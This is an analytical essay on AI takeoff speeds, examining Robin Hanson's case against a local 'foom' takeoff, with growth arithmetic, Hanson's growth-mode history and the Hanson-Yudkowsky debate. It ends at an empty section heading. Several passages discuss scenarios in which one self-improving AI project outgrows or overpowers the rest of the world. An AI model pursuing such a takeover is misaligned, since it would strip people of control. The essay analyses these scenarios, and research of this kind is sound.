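# Can gradual, widely shared AI progress still cause an abrupt economic transition? Robin Hanson's objection to fast takeoff examined

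## What can be fast and what can be slow when AI advances

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People have long disagreed about how fast this would happen, and the best-known debate was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that many AI projects will advance together and that none will outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought that AI would take anywhere from a few hours to a few years to shoot past human intelligence, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

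Hanson doubts that one project will pull away from the others, but this leaves open how fast they all move. The essay places him among those who expect slow change, with a revolution that takes decades or centuries. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that if the next change follows the pattern of the last two, the time in which world output doubles would fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month.

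"Takeoff" covers at least three questions. The first is how fast capability rises, meaning what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The second is how fast economic output responds. The third is how concentrated the gains are, and whether one project ends up with most of the power or many firms and countries share it.

Writers often answer two of these questions together. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread over many people, which ties the speed of the change to the number of people behind it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term* found words such as "smooth" and "sharp" too abstract, and wrote that the difference that stands out most in concrete scenarios is whether one project, company or country takes off alone.

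### Two yardsticks for speed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, supplied the most familiar durations in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence and stops when machines are radically superintelligent, meaning far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom's yardstick therefore measures capability. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind it:

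$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow as a promising system attracted investment, and to grow even faster once the system did most of the work of improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

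The equation does not include output. Concentration enters indirectly, because one of the milestones on Bostrom's curve is the point at which a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilization. Whether a system ever reaches that point depends on how much civilization advances in the meantime. If rival systems improve at the same pace, the leader can pass every fixed human standard and still not surpass everyone else combined.

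Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a test based on the economy instead. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff to classify. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one, and the slightly worse AI will already change the economy a great deal. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

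Another measure, used by Tom Davidson, is the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years.

### Doubling times

Both Hanson and Christiano reason in doubling times, so the arithmetic is worth setting out. A quantity that grows by a fraction $g$ each year doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

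years. For growth of a few percent, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3.1% |
| 15 years | 4.7% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month | 409,500% |

Hanson gave the 15-year doubling time in 2008, and the world economy has since been growing more slowly than that. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected growth of 3.0% for 2026, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that the forecast was 3.1% by October. At 3.1%, output doubles in about 23 years. The difference between 15 and 23 years is small compared with how far both are from a doubling every year.

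Christiano's test uses the word "slow" oddly. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as today's. If growth rose from 3% to 19% within a few years, that alone would be an *abrupt economic transition*, meaning a several-fold rise in the growth rate of world output within a few years, whoever owns the AI. Under the test, the takeoff would still be "slow", provided the first doubling within a single year came later.

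AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) generalized the test to any length of time, looking for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such remote periods are sparse, so neither case is strong evidence. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff.

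### When the answers come apart

A jump in capability need not show up in output. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over this, and Yudkowsky's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Unlike the first version, the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out protein structure. Yet Yudkowsky argued that neither had done much to the world outside the laboratory, because invention was no longer the main source of delay. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was bureaucratic, so cutting the design time to an hour would hardly bring the vaccine forward.

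Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its trend until a very powerful AI ends the world. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, if whatever the AI then builds counts as output, but anyone watching growth statistics would get no warning. Christiano replies that developers will be trying to make AI useful all along, so usefulness should rise with capability instead of arriving in one leap at the end. The vaccine case shows that a bottleneck can absorb one improvement, but it does not settle the two men's disagreement about whether bottlenecks would absorb nearly all of them.

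Ordinary measurements also show the gap between the two speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a measure of the longest tasks AI agents can complete on their own with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human professional would need. This task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly ten times in six years. An economy growing at 3% a year grows by about a fifth in that time. The two numbers are in different units, and we shouldn't expect a doubling of task length to double anything measured in money.

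Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages of AI progress. First, a capability exists, usually inside the company that developed it. Next, people build it into widely used products and work routines. Finally, it begins to affect productivity, labor markets or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Output can also change a great deal without any leap in what AI can do, if firms adopt modest improvements very quickly.

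Output can also grow quickly without becoming more concentrated. If a thousand firms each produce a thousandth of world output, and all of them adopt similar AI systems and double their production within a year, world output doubles but each firm's share stays the same. The Industrial Revolution is a real but much slower example. People in different places built on one another's gears, steam engines and railways, and growth rose without any one inventor or company coming to own the result.

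The opposite scenario is a *local takeoff*, or "foom", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources quickly grows more powerful than the rest of the world. The two scenarios differ in how large the leader's share is and how long the followers need to reach the leader's current level. The number of months the transition takes and the growth rate can't distinguish them.

### How easily machines replace people

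How much a given rise in AI capability increases output depends heavily on how easily machine work can replace human work, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*.

A baker who runs out of brown eggs can use white ones. The two are almost perfect substitutes, so if white eggs became slightly cheaper, the baker would buy almost no brown ones. But a cake needs both eggs and flour in fairly fixed amounts, so once the flour runs out, even free eggs don't help the baker make more cakes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers who want to keep costs down increase their use of it relative to the other. It is very large for brown and white eggs and close to zero for eggs and flour.

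The standard formula assumes that this number stays the same however much of each input is in use, hence its name, *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES. With machine labor $M$ and human labor $H$, output is

$$Y = \left[\,a M^{\rho} + (1-a) H^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on machine labor and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. When $\rho$ equals 1 the elasticity is infinite and the inputs simply add up. As $\rho$ approaches 0 the elasticity approaches 1, and the formula turns into $M^{a}H^{1-a}$. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity the elasticity goes to zero, and the scarcer input alone sets output. The form is flexible enough that Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used a version of it for another purpose, to join successive periods of growth into one history of world output.

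The same increase in machine labor can raise output by very different amounts, depending on how easily machines substitute for human labor. With equal weights and one unit of each kind of labor, output is 1. If machine labor then rises a hundredfold while human labor stays constant, output rises to 50.5 when the two are perfect substitutes, to 10 when the elasticity of substitution is 1, and to 1.98 when it is one half. In the last case, output cannot exceed 2 however much machine labor is added.

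The perfect-substitute case also shows how steady progress in AI can make economic growth accelerate sharply. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, supposes that AI output triples every year and that total output is the sum of AI and human output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at a little over 1, AI output rises to about 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 over the next five years. Total output grows by 2% in the first year, then by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

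AI output grew at the same rate throughout. Total output came very close to doubling over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test. The calculation gives the same result whether the AI belongs to one company or to ten thousand.

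## Hanson's argument that no single project will outrun the world

Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he finds a local takeoff implausible. In the scenario he attacked in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine starts out weak enough that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat it, and within a few weeks it is strong enough to take over the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a similar jump, which would take weeks or hours and leave one AI able to make technological advances in a short time that would take humans decades.

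Early in the 2008 debate, in posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined a company named UberTool that had found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company planned to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

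Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build tools that would improve one another, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted that anyone would compare a computer mouse with an AI that improves itself.

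### How much faster the project would have to grow

Hanson's central question in 2014 was how a small project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. He gave no formula, but simple algebra shows how large an advantage the project would need.

Suppose the project starts with a share $s$ of the world's capacity to produce and innovate, and everyone else has $1-s$. If the project's capacity grows at a continuous rate $g_p$ and everyone else's at $g_w$, the ratio between them after a time $t$ is

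$$R(t) = \frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{(g_p-g_w)t}$$

The project matches everyone else when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when

$$(g_p-g_w)\,t = \ln\frac{1-s}{s}$$

Dividing the right-hand side by $\ln 2$ gives the number of times the project must double relative to the rest of the world.

| Starting share of world capacity | Doublings needed relative to everyone else | Time per doubling, if it all happens in four weeks |
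|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 8.8 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4.2 days |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.8 days |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 2.1 days |
| One millionth | 19.9 | 1.4 days |

A project with a thousandth of the world's capacity would have to double about ten more times than the rest of the world to catch up. When Hanson was writing, the world economy took about fifteen years to double.

Only a difference between the two growth rates changes the project's share, so AI that speeds up everyone equally leaves that share unchanged. If the project has a lasting edge and always grows at one and a half times everyone else's rate, it needs about 300 years to catch up when the rest of the world doubles every 15 years, but only about 20 months when the rest of the world doubles every month. Faster growth everywhere therefore shortens the time it takes for an existing edge to lead to dominance, though it does not create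 the edge.

The formula simplifies by treating capacity as a single quantity. A project would need ten doublings to outgrow the world, but one that was far ahead in weapons or hacking might overpower everyone else with fewer, without matching their total output.

### Many parts, improved a little at a time

Hanson doubts that any project could find ten such doublings mainly because of his view of intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He thinks human brains are good at this because evolution has filled them with well-honed modules, each suited to some kind of work, and most tasks use many modules at once. Similarly, a software system that innovates well across a wide range of subjects probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that innovates far better than the rest of the world needs far better versions of thousands of modules.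 He thinks that is much more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) explains that the more modules a system has, the less improving any one of them raises its overall performance. If a thousand modules contribute equally to an average, doubling the quality of one raises that average by a tenth of a percent. Hanson compared the modules to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a big lead in its own industry, but the lead was small next to the world economy, because better search does not help a firm mine copper or run hospitals.

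People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a general factor, *g*. This seems to be evidence for a single underlying ability, which a project might find and improve. Hanson replied that the pattern would appear even if every module varied independently, because different tasks use overlapping sets of modules. He is right that the correlation doesn't prove there is a single underlying ability, but it doesn't rule one out either.

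Hanson also compared superintelligence to industry. Industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to operate it, so no blacksmith in the year 1000 could have forged it alone and used it to rule his town. Someone at the time who had heard that industry was coming, and that it would be powerful and involve iron and coal, might have imagined that one could. Hanson thinks superintelligence is likewise the wrong sort of thing for one project to invent. But the analogy assumes the point in dispute, which is whether intelligence is more like industry or more like a single invention.

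For evidence, Hanson looked at the *lumpiness* of progress, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If progress is lumpy, one lucky team can jump far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He added that big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

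Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. If AI arrived as one lump at an unpredictable moment, with an average wait of two centuries, it would have about a one in 200 chance of arriving next year. If AI requires many small pieces, its arrival date is much less random, and researchers can judge roughly how far they have come.

Hanson's other main evidence, in a 2018 post, came from a paper in *Science* on citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year gives nearly the same distribution in most disciplines, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, he argued, its citations should be unusually lumpy too.

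Citations are weak evidence here because they record how much attention a paper gets, which need not be proportional to how much it improved anything. Hanson himself noted that researchers might cite advances according to their rank within a field, which would give every field the same curve however unequal its advances were, but he thought this unlikely. Still, a measure that comes out nearly the same for every field may be poor at detecting a field that differs. The locomotives are better evidence because speed and efficiency measure performance directly, but they concern a machine that does only one task.

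Hanson acknowledged that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions. Human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, yet humans took over the planet. He told AI Impacts that the crucial change was probably a modest improvement in people's ability to watch and copy others and to control their own movements and sounds. This was enough to pass a threshold beyond which each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. He concluded that no great architectural insight separates us from chimpanzees. Someone who expects foom can cite the same facts as support, since a few modest improvements were enough for humans to take over once they passed the threshold.

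### Why others would share the gains

To outrun the world, a project that found a large advance would still have to stop everyone else from benefiting. Hanson argued in 2014 that innovators usually sell access to what they make, which funds their next project and lets buyers build on the improvement. A project that keeps its work secret denies others this help, but it gives up the revenue it needs to grow. Better software also makes it easier to write still better software, but a project gains little ground from this if outsiders benefit nearly as much. Hanson also thought that most software advances had been waiting for hardware to become cheap enough, and cheaper hardware is available to everyone.

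In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. The lead grows when designs depend on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later wins easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested several more, many of which Hanson added. Yudkowsky focused mostly on how differently the competitors are designed, how early wins build on themselves, and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He and Hanson disagreed about how strong each factor would be.

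Hanson argues from history that innovations have increasingly spread beyond the groups that made them. The first humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy what humans did nor trade with them. Farming and industry spread much more widely. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thinks Europeans were better than others at innovating during the Industrial Revolution, but their innovations spread because they needed to trade with the rest of the world. A lone AI would be an exception only if it needed nothing from anyone else in any domain.

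The trend rests on three cases, which Hanson described as a useful but weak guide in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). Trade also protects less than he suggests, since Europeans in those centuries traded all over the world and still conquered much of it.

### The exception for brain emulations

Hanson does allow for one kind of sudden jump. A *brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so much of its value could arrive at once, when the last missing piece is added. Its makers also wouldn't have to invent thousands of modules. They would copy the ones that evolution built, which would move a lot of intelligence from humans to machines in one step.

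This undercuts the argument from modules and small steps, but not the argument about leaks. Rivals could still license the method or work it out themselves, unless the first team grew very fast before they did. The exception also brings Hanson little closer to Bostrom, who thought ordinary software was fairly likely to reach human level before emulations did. Bostrom expected that even if emulations came first and power stayed dispersed, a later explosion in software would produce a *singleton*, a single power that rules the world.

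### A mind that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's case for foom starts from the idea of an *optimization process*, his term for anything that reliably finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. He separates the designs from the process that makes them. Natural selection produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, but the process of mutation and selection hardly changed. On the rare occasions when it did, as with the invention of cells, DNA and sex, a new epoch of life began. Similarly, writing and science improved how people think, but the human brain still has the same parts it had in the first farmers.

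An AI that could redesign itself would break this pattern, because it could improve its own ability to improve. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If $x$ is the distance covered, then $dx/dt = c$, and the graph is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then $dx/dt = kx$, and the graph is an exponential curve. He expected an AI that fed its ideas back into itself to get nowhere below some threshold of ability and to "go foom", or improve explosively, above it.

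The ten doublings in the overtaking formula need not come at a steady pace. If the first takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under two months.

Improvements might instead get harder to find so quickly that the feedback fades. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors, and that each step towards the human brain did not seem to take exponentially longer than the last. That is some evidence that better minds are not prohibitively hard to reach from worse ones. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be for an AI to improve its own design, and Yudkowsky wrote that such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

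The first of Hanson's two replies was that the theory was new and untested, whereas economists had spent decades studying what makes growth speed up. He wrote in 2013 that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had risen suddenly and stayed high only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He argued that one more influence, such as the ability of AIs to alter their own design, was therefore unlikely to cause another such rise unless there was some special reason to think it would. He did not expect a brilliant new architecture to provide that reason, because in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

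Hanson's other, more damaging reply was that Yudkowsky had a theory of how fast growth would be but had not yet said what it implied about how unequally the gains would be shared. Self-improvement can explain why AI systems might get better very quickly. But if several groups have self-improving systems, $g_w$ rises along with $g_p$, and the project gets no closer to the ten relative doublings. A fast takeoff would be local only if one project crossed the threshold well before the others.

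Bostrom gave a reason to expect a single project to outrun the world. He thought the delays between AI projects would resemble those between countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years and sometimes decades. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest rival is a year behind, the first project goes through it alone. That project only has to start first, even if it was no better at innovating than the rest of the world beforehand, because it then grows at a rate nobody else has reached.

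The reasoning is valid, but Hanson denies both of its assumptions, that there is a steep stretch to reach and that a project climbs it mainly by its own efforts. He complained that Bostrom's graph kept the ability of human civilization flat while the project's rose steeply, as if the project shared nothing and the tools on sale outside it never improved. If the steep stretch depends on thousands of improvements made around the world, a project that is a year ahead today has no private source of growth to exploit during that year.

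### The premises against AI since 2020

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind unveiled in 2017, renewed the argument. The program taught itself the board game Go by playing, without using human knowledge of the game, and became better than any previous player. Yudkowsky thought it fit his own hypothesis much better than Hanson's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, uses Go to show how briefly AI can stay at human level, since programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year.

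Hanson answered in 2018 that one large AI advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the usual size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and Hanson's answer included the test of machine learning's citations. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but left the question open.

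Go is a single task, so the program did not refute the idea that general intelligence needs many modules. The dispute over whether future AI would be one system or many tested that idea more directly. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discussed a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that deep learning had repeatedly done better when a single system learned a whole task than when people divided the task into parts. He expected one unified agent to beat a collection of services at most tasks, once somebody could build it. Hanson wrote that many people were impressed that machine-learning systems seemed to have less visible structure than the systems they had replaced. He thought it a vast exaggeration to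 conclude that much broader future systems would have little internal structure, because even the best current ones had a lot of it and broader ones would need a lot more.

Shah's side of that exchange now looks stronger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. Since then, developers have trained successive general models that improve at writing, programming, mathematics and many other tasks together. Hanson may still be right that such a model contains thousands of specialized parts, but one round of training improves many of them at once. Open Philanthropy had suggested to him in 2016 that a few insights into learning might produce a very complicated system, because the system would build up the complexity itself. Hanson's comparison with industries fails for such models, because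 no single investment makes a firm better at search, mining and medicine together.

The pace of progress is also evidence against the module premise. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because he thought so much remained to be built piece by piece. Since then, the length of task that AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months.

It is harder to tell whether Hanson himself has revised the premise. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania lists a "Foom Update" from May 2022 among Hanson's main pieces on the subject, and introduces a podcast in which Hanson still considered it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff would end the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson restating his view that innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy. His recent blog posts are mostly about other subjects. Of the twelve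 published between September 18 and October 26, 2026, ten concern culture or morality. Only one, "Don't Other AIs", has AI in its title, and it starts from the human habit of treating outsiders as alien.

His premises about sharing have held up much better than the one about modules. The *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is as good a candidate for a big lump as any in recent AI. Researchers at Google published how it worked in 2017, so OpenAI and others could build on it, and its inventors gained no lasting lead. Several firms now make general models of similar strength. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly review of AI news from November, covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It reports that OpenAI's best model matched Anthropic's on one capabilities index and came three points behind on another. These firms sell access to their models,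 as Hanson expected, and depend on customers and investors to pay for the next ones. None of them resembles the "small project machine in a basement" that he attributed to Yudkowsky.

This does not refute Yudkowsky's theory, because a threshold can lie ahead of all the projects. Before anyone crosses it, rivals may well stay close together, with people still directing much of the research and ideas passing between firms. The theory is about what the first system to cross would do in the weeks before the second one did. General models have made one part of the theory easier to believe, since a single improvement in how a model learns can now raise its ability at many tasks at once. A project that found such an improvement and kept it secret would no longer need to reinvent thousands of modules, but it would still have to double ten times before anyone else found the same improvement.

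## Why Hanson still expects the whole economy to speed up sharply

Although Hanson rejects a local takeoff, he has expected the whole economy to speed up enormously for almost thirty years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he told a mailing list that the doubling time of world output might fall to between one month and four years, possibly within the next 50 years or so. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he conceded that he was basically predicting a "singularity", the futurists' word for change so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it.

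Hanson has two arguments for expecting a sharp speedup. The older one is an extrapolation from the history of world output, and the other starts from how quickly factories pay for themselves.

### Two million years of output

Hanson made the historical argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and substantially revised in October 2000. The May 2000 version gives the numbers in full.

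Nobody measured world output until the last century or two. The economist Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population, reasoning that when most people lived close to subsistence, their number was a fair guide to how much they produced. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence that there were about ten thousand humans two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points.

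He then described the series as a sequence of *growth modes*, long periods each with one typical growth rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, but it grows faster than the old one and eventually overtakes it. His preferred fit in the May 2000 version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
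| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming grew nearly 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry nearly 150 times as fast as farming.

The last row looks odd because the Industrial Revolution began long before 2020 and world output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In this fit, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that it is only half complete in 2020. Hanson repeated the point in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, writing that the world was slowly approaching a real industrial doubling time of about six years.

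The May 2000 version also has a simpler fit, the sum of four exponential curves, in which industry has a doubling time of 15 years. But this fit needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson could not say what this mode was, and it seemed only to smooth the curve.

### Sharp and smooth transitions

To avoid the extra mode, Hanson joined his three curves with a formula that allows each transition to be sudden or gradual. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ the output of the new one, total output is

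$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

The power $a$ controls how sharp the transition is. Suppose the old mode grows at a rate $g_x$ and the new one at $g_y$. Differentiating the formula shows that total output grows at a weighted average of the two rates:

$$g = (1-w)\,g_x + w\,g_y, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(g_y-g_x)t}}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the two modes were equal. The weight $w$ on the new mode rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a larger $a$ makes the curve steeper. When the new mode is much faster than the old one, $w$ rises from 10% to 90% in about $6.3/a$ doubling times of the new mode.

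A power of 1 simply adds the old and new economies together, as if they existed side by side without affecting each other. Higher powers make the transition sharper, and lower powers make it smoother. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. The main part of the farming transition therefore took fewer than three of farming's doubling times, or about 2,400 years. The same part of the industrial transition takes nearly seventy of industry's doubling times, or more than 400 years. The industrial transition is therefore faster in calendar years but much smoother relative to the growth rate it leads to.

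Hanson explains that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, so farming mostly replaced hunting. But farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

The powers in his formula can't be converted into elasticities of substitution, even though the formula looks like the CES production function. The usual conversion, $1/(1-\rho)$, turns a power of 2.4 into an elasticity of about −0.7, which makes no sense for two inputs to production. It turns a power of 0.094 into an elasticity of 1.1, which economists would read as mild substitution, whereas Hanson reads the same power as strong complementarity because his dividing line is a power of 1. The powers describe the shape of a curve drawn through 54 points, not how easily a firm can replace a worker with a machine.

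### Projecting the next mode

Hanson assumed that the next jump in the growth rate would resemble the earlier ones. He counted three, including the jump to hunting from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. Each jump had shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gave him a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

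Those figures are from May 2000. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the October revision, in which Hanson changed the doubling time to "roughly two weeks or less". The revised abstract gives it as "days, not years", but Hanson also wrote there that the history only "weakly suggests" such a change.

In the May version, Hanson simulated a transition with a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks, using the same smooth power of 0.094 he had found for industry. If the new mode first noticeably affected growth in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would be growing by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

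His later statements are less extreme. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* has the economy doubling every month or faster, and more recently he has written of a doubling every few months. The more recent figure roughly follows if the 15-year doubling time is industry's true speed. That is about sixty times as fast as farming, and another sixtyfold jump would cut the doubling time to three months.

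The date of the next transition is much harder to project. If industry had lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave Hanson dates from 2067 to 2120. He also tested the method by refitting his curves to only the data up to 1900. The preferred fit then gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

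Growth since 2000 has also been slower than expected. At the midpoint of the transition, the economy should grow at about half the full industrial rate, or nearly 6% a year, but the world economy now grows at about 3%. It may never reach the doubling time of 6.3 years on which the projection of weeks depends. The projection of months is safer because it starts from a speed that the world economy has already reached.

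### How much the history can support

Three jumps are very few to extrapolate from. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a LessWrong post, objects that anyone who predicts a fourth value from three data points should have massive error bars, unless they have a simple model of what generates the values. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess if they do. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as calling Hanson's arguments "astoundingly weak".

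It is also unclear whether there were separate modes at all. Growth may have accelerated continuously, through a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. A simple equation for this is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $y$ is output, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ is the strength of the feedback. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If $B$ is positive, each doubling takes only $2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before. With $B$ at one half, for example, an economy that now doubles in 23 years would take about 16 years over the next doubling and 11.5 over the one after that, and would become infinitely large in about 79 years. Real economies would hit physical limits first.

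Hanson rejected the simplest curve of this kind because its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his own fits, and because it reached infinity in 2004. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because his fits have eight adjustable numbers and the simple curve has two or three, so his were bound to follow the data more closely. He also didn't ask whether ordinary ups and downs around a steadily accelerating trend could have produced the same bumps.

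He later looked to prehistory for support, arguing in *Testing My Growth Model* that if the transition to farming was about as smooth as the one to industry, then growth should have risen gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a sudden revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago. New finds seemed to support this. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a settlement in Jordan from 20,000 years ago was full of objects typical of much later sites. But continuous acceleration would also produce gradual change, so the finds do not favor growth modes over the feedback loop.

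The case for a future speed-up does not depend much on whether past growth came in distinct modes or accelerated continuously. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that both descriptions suggest a dramatic rise in growth this century, with physical limits not long after. The recent slowdown is a greater problem for both. If bigger economies reliably grew faster, growth today would be well above its level of fifty years ago, and it isn't. One explanation is that the feedback loop broke when richer people began having fewer children, so more output no longer led to correspondingly more people. AI could restore the loop if machines can do the work of the missing people, a possibility relevant to Hanson's other argument.

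### Factories that build factories

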